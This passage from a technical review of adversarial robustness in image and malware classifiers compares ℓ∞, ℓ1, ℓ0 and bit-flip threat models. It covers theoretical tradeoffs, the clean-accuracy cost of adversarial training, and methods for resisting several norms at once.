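| 10 flips | 1 | 1 |
| 20 flips | 1 | 2 |

Concentrating the weights on a few inputs limits the damage from ℓ∞ attacks, while spreading them evenly limits the damage from ℓ1 attacks. For bit flips, the better choice depends on k, the number of bits the attacker can flip.

### What training does to the weights

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, worked out what ℓ∞ training does to a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1. The worst-case loss on an example is

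$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|\Big).$$

The formula no longer contains the perturbation, but it subtracts ε from the margin for every unit of weight. A unit of weight on feature i also adds the mean of y·xᵢ, the feature's average agreement with the label, to the average margin. Roughly, then, a feature increases the margin only if this agreement exceeds ε. Training therefore drops the weak features and leaves a few large weights on the strong ones.

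Under ℓ1, the penalty is ε times the largest weight only. Once one weight reaches a given size, raising the others to that size adds no penalty, so the model benefits from using even features weakly correlated with the label. Training therefore produces many small weights of similar size. Training against k flips penalizes the k largest weights, and its effect falls between those of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training.

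Tsipras and colleagues saw the ℓ∞ threshold in practice when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while ℓ∞ training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels resisted ℓ∞ attacks better than the adversarially trained one. For linear models, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also links ℓ∞ robustness to sparse weights and notes that dense weights can be nearly optimal under ℓ2.

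Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested the opposite case on spam and malicious PDF files. Their spam filter used 200 binary features, each recording whether a word appeared, and the attacker could switch any of them. The PDF detector counted 114 keywords, and the attacker could only add more. In both tests, the classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight held up best as the attacker changed more features. Each experiment used only 500 training examples. The penalty also matches an ℓ1 attacker exactly, but only approximately matches an attacker who flips bits.

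A second result from the PDF test fits the formula for flips. One classifier was more secure than a standard support vector machine even though its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues explain that their measure of evenness covers all the weights, but an attacker who can only add keywords can't exploit all of them.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

To study these effects without choosing a particular classifier, Tsipras and colleagues invented a data distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is random noise with a slight lean towards the label:

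$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1), \qquad i = 1, \dots, d.$$

Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where y is the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these features and η = 0.02. Each feature has the same sign as the label only 50.8% of the time, but their sum has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

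An ℓ1 attack of size 2 lowers the average sum of the weak features from 200 to 198, and accuracy falls to 97.6%. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.04 lowers every weak feature by twice its average value. This lowers the average sum by 400, to −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%.

The strong feature shows the reverse pattern. Its value is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.04 can't alter its sign, but an ℓ1 attack of size 2 can turn 1 into −1. The table assumes that the strong feature is right 97.7% of the time, as the sum is. The last row shows the classifier with the highest possible accuracy on clean inputs, which gives the strong feature a weight of 3.76 and each weak feature a weight of 0.04.

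| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ = 0.04 | ℓ1 = 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Strong feature alone | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Best combination for clean inputs | 99.5% | 13.3% | 84.1% | 48.7% |

The same reasoning applies to bit flips when the features are binary. Suppose that one strong bit matches the label 97.7% of the time and each of 10,000 weak bits matches it 51% of the time. A majority vote of the weak bits is then also right 97.7% of the time. One flip defeats the strong bit, but ten flips lower the majority's accuracy only to 96.4%. With 100 flips it falls to 50%, and with 200 to 2.3%. A classifier can therefore resist a few flips by relying on many weak features, as it can with an ℓ1 attack. Many flips defeat the weak features, as an ℓ∞ attack does, and also the strong bit. The weak features stop helping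 at around √d flips, where d is the number of bits. This is the same scale as the threshold that Delgosha and colleagues proved for truncated classifiers.

### Why no classifier beats chance on average

All three averages in the table are below 50%. Tramèr and Boneh proved that if the ℓ∞ budget is 2η and the ℓ1 budget is 2, no classifier on this distribution, linear or not, can have an average robust accuracy above 50% across the two attacks. A classifier that always gives the same answer would reach 50%. They call such pairs of attacks mutually exclusive perturbations.

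The proof needs only two specific attacks. The ℓ∞ attack shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The ℓ1 attack reverses the sign of the strong feature and leaves the weak ones alone.

Take an input from class +1 and apply the ℓ∞ attack. Its strong feature still points to +1, and its weak features now point to −1. Now apply the ℓ1 attack to an input from class −1. Its strong feature now points to +1, and its weak features still point to −1. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped. Let a be the probability of answering +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and let b be the probability of answering +1 in the opposite case. Then

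$$\text{accuracy}_{\infty} = \tfrac12(1 + a - b), \qquad \text{accuracy}_{1} = \tfrac12(1 + b - a).$$

The two always add up to 1. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower them.

The theorem says nothing about other distributions, and even on this one it depends on the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh give an example with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η and an ℓ1 budget of 3. For 10,000 weak features with η = 0.02, their classifier predicts the sign of

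$$3\cdot\mathrm{sign}(x_0) + 0.02\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i.$$

When the strong feature is right, this score leans towards the label by 3 + 4 = 7 on average. The ℓ∞ attack, now of size 0.03, lowers the second part by 6. The ℓ1 attack flips the first part from 3 to −3, which also lowers the score by 6, and the rest of its budget barely affects the weak features. Under either attack, the score still leans towards the label by about 1, and the classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy even if the attacker can choose between the two attacks for each input.

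The classifier must use only the sign of x₀, because the same ℓ1 attack could change the score of a linear classifier with the term 3x₀ by 9. Tramèr and Boneh show that no linear classifier beats chance at these budgets. Even the classifier that uses the sign fails if the attacker can mix the two attacks. Two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget removes the weak features' correlation with the label, and a third of the ℓ1 budget sets the strong feature to zero, so the perturbed input contains no information about the label.

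Networks trained on images do better than the theorem would allow. The ℓ1-trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier averaged 59.8% over ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and a network trained on both had a union accuracy of 61.1%. Guessing would give 10% with ten classes, compared with 50% in the theorem. The theorem doesn't establish a fundamental limitation for photographs, although *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) calls mutually exclusive perturbations a "fundamental limitation". Tramèr and Boneh describe their distribution as much simpler than real data. They suggest that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial patterns that share some of the distribution's properties.

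### From weights to gradients

Over a small enough change to the input, a deep network's loss is nearly linear, and the input gradient plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that a small attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient. For an ℓ∞ attack, this norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for an ℓ1 attack it is the largest absolute value. They also showed that, for small ε, training on equal parts clean and attacked images amounts to adding a penalty of ε/2 times that norm to the ordinary loss.

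In their experiments, networks with larger gradients were consistently more vulnerable, but training against one norm also helped against others. This is compatible with the formula, because training that shrinks the whole gradient lowers both its sum and its largest entry.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested the linear approximation by training an ImageNet transformer on clean images only, with a penalty on the sum of the gradient's entries. The network kept 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ = 4/255, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarial training. The linear approximation therefore seems to account for most of the robustness at this budget. It should work less well at larger budgets, where the loss can deviate more from linear.

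If the comparison with linear classifiers holds, ℓ∞ training should also make gradients sparse. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow without limit while ε and the weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, shrink to zero at matching rates. Training then approaches a classifier that is as accurate as possible on clean data and, among all such classifiers, has the smallest value of

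$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f].$$

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input, [f] measures the network's complexity, and α is the ratio of weight decay to ε. The first term is the average sum of the gradient's entries. Penalizing this sum favours gradients with few large entries, as it did for weights. ℓ2 training replaces the sum with the gradient's straight-line length, which does not favour such gradients.

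The theorem covers two-class classification and a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard method only for certain loss functions. Lunk and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on deeper networks with standard adversarial training. They measured gradient sparsity with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. Rescaling the gradient doesn't change the index, so shrinking all entries by the same factor doesn't count as sparsity.

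For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, larger ℓ∞ training budgets gave sparser gradients. On the ResNet-18, weight decay alone made almost no difference. Training on ℓ2 attacks changed the sum of the gradient's entries, but sparsity stayed about the same, falling slightly as the budget grew. The increase in sparsity therefore seems to come from the ℓ∞ attack rather than from adversarial training in general.

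The effect can be modest. In networks with one hidden layer that classified images as frogs or ships, the index was about 0.12 after ordinary training and 0.20 after ℓ∞ training. For an image with 3,072 values, this means the effective number of gradient entries fell from about 2,390 to about 1,980. Even in the ImageNet network, most entries were close to zero but very few were exactly zero, so a deep network doesn't discard weak features as completely as a linear classifier does.

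A more concentrated gradient helps an ℓ1 attacker, who can use the budget on the largest entries. This fits the earlier finding that ℓ1-APGD needed large changes to single values to keep its success against two ℓ∞-trained transformers. But SLIDE kept 97% of its success under a cap of 64/255 when Shirian and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 transformer, so the evidence from attacks is mixed.

Researchers can also choose the training penalty to produce other gradient patterns. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) shows that, to a first approximation, each penalty on the attack's perturbation δ corresponds to a particular penalty on the gradient.

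### Large changes to a few values

The linear approximation is least reliable for ℓ0 attacks, where each changed value can change by a large amount. As the truncation example showed, a single unbounded value can change a linear classifier's prediction, even if the weights are evenly spread. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran et al., 2019) extends this argument to deep networks with m classes.

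In a piecewise linear network, the input space divides into regions within which the m class scores are linear functions of the input. Inside one region, changing about m input values is usually enough to move all m scores in any desired direction, much as m equations can usually be solved with m unknowns. When the input reaches the edge of a region, the attacker continues in the next one with the same values, so the number of changed values stays at about m however many regions the attack crosses. In a test on handwritten digits, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways made a network classify a digit as any other digit.

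This argument holds only for values that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs or bits. Limits on pixel values make it useful to spread the evidence over many pixels, because no single pixel can then outweigh the rest.

### Why the protection is lopsided

The mutual exclusion theorem treats ℓ∞ and ℓ1 alike, but on CIFAR-10, ℓ1 training protected against ℓ∞ attacks much better than ℓ∞ training protected against ℓ1 attacks. The attack budgets may explain this difference. On a linear classifier, scaling down an attack reduces its damage in the same proportion. An attack that must shrink by a factor of k to fit another budget can therefore do at most k times as much damage as the best attack within that budget.

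At Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 budgets, an ℓ∞ attack can change an image by a total of about 48, so scaling the change down to about a sixth of its size brings it within the ℓ1 budget of 7.8. An ℓ1 attack can change a single value by 1, so it may have to be scaled down to 1/64 of its size to fit the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| | Most damage by ℓ∞, relative to the best ℓ1 attack | Most damage by ℓ1, relative to the best ℓ∞ attack |
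|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 times | 64 times |
| MNIST | 24 times | 3 times |

A classifier that withstands ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly protected against ℓ∞ attacks, while the guarantee that ℓ∞ robustness gives against ℓ1 attacks is about ten times weaker. ℓ1-trained networks also resisted pixel-sparse attacks better than ℓ∞-trained ones, which is consistent with the same reasoning. An attack on 20 pixels has to shrink at most fivefold to fit an ℓ1 budget of 12, but up to 32-fold to fit an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

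On MNIST, the factors are consistent with the failure of ℓ1 training against ℓ∞ attacks, but not with the failure of ℓ∞ training against ℓ1 attacks. The threshold filters described earlier explain the discrepancy, because scaling down an attack on a network with these filters can remove its effect entirely. When Scionis and colleagues compared 30 published defences, a high rank under one norm didn't imply a high rank under the others, and the training norm didn't reliably predict which models were robust across norms.

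## How much clean accuracy does each threat model cost?

Adversarial training nearly always lowers clean accuracy, but papers on robust models seldom say by how much. They usually compare a new robust model only with earlier robust models. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary networks.

### Robust models and their ordinary counterparts

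The size of the loss depends on which ordinary model serves as the reference. Bunzel used several:

- the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard, the median one, and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that used extra training data
- the best ordinary model available in the year the robust model came out
- an ordinary model with the same architecture.

The same-architecture reference comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel found a match for 184 models, but only 90 of the matches were exact. For the other 94, Bunzel used a related architecture because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the model's own. The table gives mean gaps in percentage points.

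| | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to same or related architecture | Gap to exact architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 models) |
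| ImageNet, ℓ∞ = 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 models) |

(Some of the study's figure captions contradict its tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, which can't be right if the mean is 87.5%.)

On CIFAR-10, comparing ℓ∞-robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture, rather than with the best ordinary model, shrinks the gap in clean accuracy by more than a third, to 8 points. That is still a large loss, because the ordinary models misclassify about 4% to 5% of images and the robust ones misclassify nearly three times as many. Comparing models from the same year changes little, because the best ordinary model had already reached 99.37% accuracy in 2019.

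The CIFAR-100 gap of −17.47 is probably too large. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model 20.21 points below its substitute, WideResNet-40-8, which implies that the substitute scored 95.34%. Bunzel lists exactly that accuracy for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, and a similar network, WideResNet-28-10, scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to use the CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. The exact-match gap of −13.96 is therefore safer to use, although it rests on only ten models.

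Other choices make the loss look too small. About a quarter of the ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 trained on extra data, while their ordinary counterparts generally did not. On ImageNet, Bunzel took many of the ordinary models' accuracies from older training recipes, although better recipes exist. This may be why one robust ImageNet model appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.39 points.

The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% clean accuracy in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.5% to 91.0%.

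ℓ2 robustness seems to cost about half as much as ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10, but the two groups contain different models. Among the ten most robust models in each group, mean clean accuracy is almost the same, at 93.65% for ℓ∞ and 93.80% for ℓ2. *VanillaBench* has no ℓ1 or ℓ0 models at all, so a comparison across norms needs studies that train one architecture under each norm.

### One architecture, trained under each norm

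Croce and Hein ran such comparisons as baselines for their work on resisting attacks in several norms at once. They trained two CIFAR-10 architectures from scratch at the usual budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. On ImageNet, with budgets of 4/255, 2 and 255, they took networks already robust under one norm and trained them for one more epoch under another. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by robust accuracy under the norm used in training.

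| | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.0% / 48.1% | 88.9% / 68.7% | 85.9% / 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 81.9% / – | 87.8% / – | 83.5% / – |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 66.4% / 35.6% | 66.5% / 46.1% | 61.0% / 30.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 72.8% / 41.7% | 71.5% / 51.4% | 65.8% / 33.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 59.1% / 31.5% | 58.7% / 40.5% | 56.8% / 28.7% |

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scored 94.4% on CIFAR-10, so ℓ∞ training lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points, ℓ1 training by 10.9 and ℓ2 training by 6.6. These losses are larger than Bunzel's averages, probably because Croce and Hein used no extra data and trained these networks for only 30 passes. The norms rank in the same order for the ResNet-18 networks. Jiang and Singh (2024) trained the same architecture against ℓ∞ attacks in *RAMP* and reached nearly the same result, with 84.2% clean and 47.4% robust accuracy.

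On ImageNet, ℓ1 training gave the lowest clean accuracy for all three architectures. This could be only partly because norms added later were trained for a single extra pass, which may not be enough to adapt fully. ℓ2 was also added later for the two transformers, DeiT-S and XCiT-S, with little or no loss of clean accuracy.

For pixel-sparse attacks, the best available comparison is the earlier one by Zhong and colleagues on CIFAR-10. With 20 pixels changed in the test, sAT lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points and sTRADES by 4.1. Both used the same norm and perturbation budget, so the 5.3-point difference came from the training loss. It is larger than the difference between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 experiments. Training malware detectors on bit flips reduces clean accuracy mostly by causing more false alarms.

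### A cheaper norm or a smaller budget?

In each table row that reports robust accuracies, the norm with the lowest clean accuracy also has the lowest robust accuracy. That norm is ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and ℓ1 on ImageNet. This pattern suggests that the loss of clean accuracy depends largely on how demanding the budget is. Compared with CIFAR-10, the ImageNet ℓ∞ budget is half as large and the ℓ1 budget is 21 times as large, while the images have 49 times as many values.

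The ranking of the norms by lost clean accuracy can also change within CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of about 7.8. ℓ1 training lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points, compared with 3.7 for ℓ∞ training. They had halved the usual ℓ∞ budget but reduced the ℓ1 budget by only about a third.

Some of Jiang and Singh's results show how much the budget matters when the method and architecture stay the same. They trained a ResNet-18 on whichever of three attacks raised the loss most. The middle row comes from Croce and Hein, who used the same method.

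| ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget | ℓ1 budget | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 85.6% |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 80.4% |
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 74.6% |

Tripling the ℓ2 budget lowered clean accuracy by nearly 6 points, even though the network was already training against the other two norms. ℓ2 training therefore appears to reduce clean accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 at least partly because its usual budget is small. In Kang and colleagues' ImageNet-100 networks, the loss also depended on the budget, ranging from 3 to 16 points for ℓ∞ training and from 2 to 18 for ℓ2 training.

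A fair comparison would use the same architecture, training data, loss, training time and attack search strength for every threat model. The baseline would be an ordinary network trained in the same way, rather than an accuracy figure taken from another paper. Matching the budgets is harder, because there is no way to convert a budget in one norm into an equivalent budget in another. Jiang and Singh compare budgets by the volume of the set of allowed changes, but volume is a poor guide in thousands of dimensions. By the standard formulas, the ℓ2 set at 0.5 has a far larger volume than the ℓ1 set at 12, yet ℓ1 training lowers clean accuracy more.

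One alternative is to train at many budgets under each norm and compare clean accuracy across them. Another is to ask people to label altered images and choose, for each norm, the largest budget at which they still see the original class. None of these studies does either. Their results support a ranking at particular budgets, with ℓ∞ training lowering clean accuracy slightly more than ℓ1 training on CIFAR-10, but they don't show that training against one norm inherently lowers it less.

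### Is the cost unavoidable?

On some data, no classifier can avoid it. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for the distribution described earlier, with one strong feature and many weak ones. If the strong feature is right with probability p and the ℓ∞ attack can shift every weak feature by 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(1-\text{clean accuracy}\big).$$

With p = 97.7%, the fraction is about 42, so a classifier with the best possible clean accuracy of 99.5% can have at most about 21% robust accuracy. A classifier with 97.7% robust accuracy has a clean error rate of at least 2.3%, which puts its clean accuracy at least 1.8 points below the best possible.

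A classifier can do better than the strong feature on clean inputs only by following the weak features in some cases where the two disagree. These cases make up about 2.3% of clean inputs, and the weak features tend to be right in them. But an attacker can make inputs from the other class look exactly the same, and those inputs are 42 times as common. Each correct answer gained on clean data therefore leads to many wrong answers under attack. This holds for any classifier, so a larger network or more data would not help.

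Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, also finds that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even with unlimited data. There, the inputs of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ or −μ and covariance Σ, which describes how much the features vary. The best weights for clean inputs and for inputs under an ℓ2 attack are

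$$w_{\text{clean}} = \Sigma^{-1}\mu, \qquad w_{\text{robust}} = (\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a number that grows with the attack budget. Adding τ treats every feature as noisier than it is, which matters most for features that are precise but small.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and an independent second feature has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. The second feature is more reliable on clean inputs but easier for an attacker to reverse. The table shows the two classifiers under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.4.

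| Best weights for | First feature | Second feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 1 | 20 | 98.7% | 8.9% |
| Attacked inputs | 0.65 | 0.37 | 86.7% | 74.3% |

The best robust classifier gives up 12 points of clean accuracy because it can no longer rely on the second feature.

Photographs may not behave like either of these distributions. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard datasets. These images were typically more than twice the usual ℓ∞ budget apart, so the cubes of allowed changes around them don't overlap, and a classifier could in principle label every point in every cube correctly. On this view, the loss of clean accuracy comes from the way networks train and generalise. But the measurement covers only the images in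 the datasets, and a classifier that separates all of them may still do badly on new ones.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, attributes the loss to models that are too simple. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, summarise the result. For one classification problem, every linear classifier satisfies

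$$(\text{error under attack}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive γ. If γ were ½, for example, a linear classifier with 1% clean error would have at least 90% error under attack. A more complex classifier may be able to avoid this. Mądry and colleagues' experiments fit this view, since their smallest networks learned nothing useful from adversarial training even though they classified well after ordinary training.

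Morris and colleagues remove the limit on complexity altogether. They consider two classes and allow any decision boundary, however complicated. They compare the boundary that minimises errors under attack with the one that minimises clean errors, and bound the distance between the two:

- at most a constant times √ε if the clean boundary can have corners
- at most a constant times ε if it is smooth.

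The result holds for every norm, including ℓ∞ and ℓ1, although what counts as smooth depends on the norm. It assumes that the class probabilities change gradually and cross cleanly at the boundary. Inputs near the boundary are then almost equally likely to belong to either class, so moving the boundary slightly adds few clean errors. For a smooth boundary, the bound on these extra errors shrinks with the square of ε, so halving ε quarters the bound.

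This doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because the theorem is informative only when ε is small enough for the data. In the smooth case, the constant typically grows in proportion to d, the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, εd is already 96, while no value can change by more than 1. A version of the theorem for finite training sets needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is roughly 10^6,900 for CIFAR-10. The theorem therefore shows that a flexible enough classifier can keep the loss small in principle, but it has little bearing on networks trained on 50,000 images.

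At least part of the loss is avoidable. Wu and colleagues raised clean accuracy by 17 points by adding generated images to their training data. Jiang and Singh made a smaller gain by changing the weight updates. For each pass through the data, they calculated one update from ordinary training and one from adversarial training. In layers where the two pointed in broadly the same direction, they mixed some of the ordinary update into the adversarial one. This raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5% and robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3%. Starting with 40 passes of ordinary training raised clean accuracy to 84.9% and left robust accuracy unchanged.

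### Does robustness use up capacity?

Superposition may also explain why robust networks have lower clean accuracy. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by letting features share directions. This works well if few features are active at once, but the features interfere with each other, and an attacker can add up many small interferences into a large error. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that robust networks have to pack their features less tightly, which would leave room for fewer features.

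Most of the evidence comes from a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 internal values and is trained to reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet under ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. Superposition can't be measured directly in real networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a network's internal values into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, as expected if those networks had less superposition. None of these experiments tests whether having less room for features lowers clean accuracy.

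Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same toy network to test which features disappear. The data had 70 weak features and 30 strong ones that were 30 times as large. At all four levels of feature sparsity tested, adversarial training dropped all the weak features and kept all the strong ones. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

The set-up made this result almost inevitable. The attack could change the input by about 10% of its average length, or roughly five times the largest value a weak feature could take. That was enough to create or erase any weak feature, so these features were of little use to the network.

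Larger networks should recover the lost accuracy if robust networks lose it because they run out of capacity, but not if they drop features because an attacker can forge them. Extra capacity doesn't help on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, for example. Elimadi's toy network fits the second explanation better, because ordinary training had shown that it had capacity for all 100 features. Nobody has yet tested this explanation on real networks, and both studies used only ℓ2 attacks.

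### When a model resists too much

A budget can also be so large that an allowed change turns the input into a real example of another class. Adversarial training still uses the original label, so the model learns to ignore a change that should alter its answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the resulting mistakes invariance-based adversarial examples. Unlike in an ordinary adversarial example, the true class changes and the model's answer stays the same.

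They built such examples from MNIST digits. For each digit, a program searched the training set for the most similar image of a different class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then made the original look more like that image, either within an ℓ∞ budget or by changing as few pixels as possible. The researchers also edited some digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

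| Change | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful ℓ0 changes altered a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. Even the standard MNIST budget of ℓ∞ = 0.3 is therefore enough to turn some digits into others.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often different models agreed with people's new labels.

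| Images | Ordinary network | ℓ∞-trained (0.3) | ℓ2-trained (2) | Defence designed for ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| ℓ0 changes | 80% | 56% | 27% | 38% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 19% | 27% |

The ordinary network did best on every kind of altered image. The ℓ∞ rows include few images because they cover only those that people relabelled. Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because the smaller changes that still lead people to relabel an image are subtler, and even the ordinary network often misses them.

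A formal guarantee doesn't prevent this problem. One model is proven to keep at least 87% accuracy under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, its agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes the original label is still right even when people now see a different digit.

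Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and ℓ1 budgets from 0 to 15, and found that networks trained at larger budgets agreed less with people. Even those trained at ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 did worse than an ordinary network.

Clean accuracy on MNIST doesn't reveal any of this, because the dataset contains few of the in-between images that would. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. A model can therefore rely on patterns that hold in the dataset but don't define the digit. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps identify an 8 in MNIST and withstands ℓ∞ changes of 0.4. The scarcity of in-between images also weakens the argument from well-separated classes, because the images in a dataset can be far apart even if many recognisable images lie between them.

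Adding small shifts and rotations during training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network. Choosing a better distance measure is also hard. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

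Perturbation budgets not far above the usual ones can change what a photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and in which 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Some researchers have nevertheless tried to train CIFAR-10 models to resist 32/255. An attack that leaves most of the image unchanged can have the same effect if the object is small, because covering it may take only a few pixels.

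## Can one model resist all of these attacks?

Tramèr and Boneh point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to a different kind of attack, may be robust to neither kind, because each attack can fool one of the classifiers. Researchers have instead trained a single network on several threat models at once. The min-max objective stays the same, but the set S becomes the union of the ℓ∞, ℓ1 and sometimes ℓ2 sets. The methods differ in how they search that union and how much computation they need.

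### Averaging the losses or taking the worst one

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies, and both start by running a separate attack on each image for every norm. The averaging strategy (AVG) trains on all the altered images. The worst-case strategy (MAX) trains only on the one with the highest loss:

$$L_{\text{AVG}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\,\max_{\delta\in S_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad L_{\text{MAX}} = \max_{p}\,\max_{\delta\in S_p} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

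Here S_p is the set of allowed changes for norm p, and n is the number of norms. Suppose an image has a loss of 2.0 under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.4 under the ℓ1 attack. AVG lowers both losses, while MAX trains only on the ℓ∞ loss for that image until the ℓ1 loss becomes larger. MAX therefore targets union accuracy directly, and AVG targets the average over the norms. The computation for both grows in proportion to the number of norms. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiment, each image needed 10 attack steps for ℓ∞ and another 20 for ℓ1.

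| CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞ = 4/255 | ℓ1 = 2000/255 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| MAX | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

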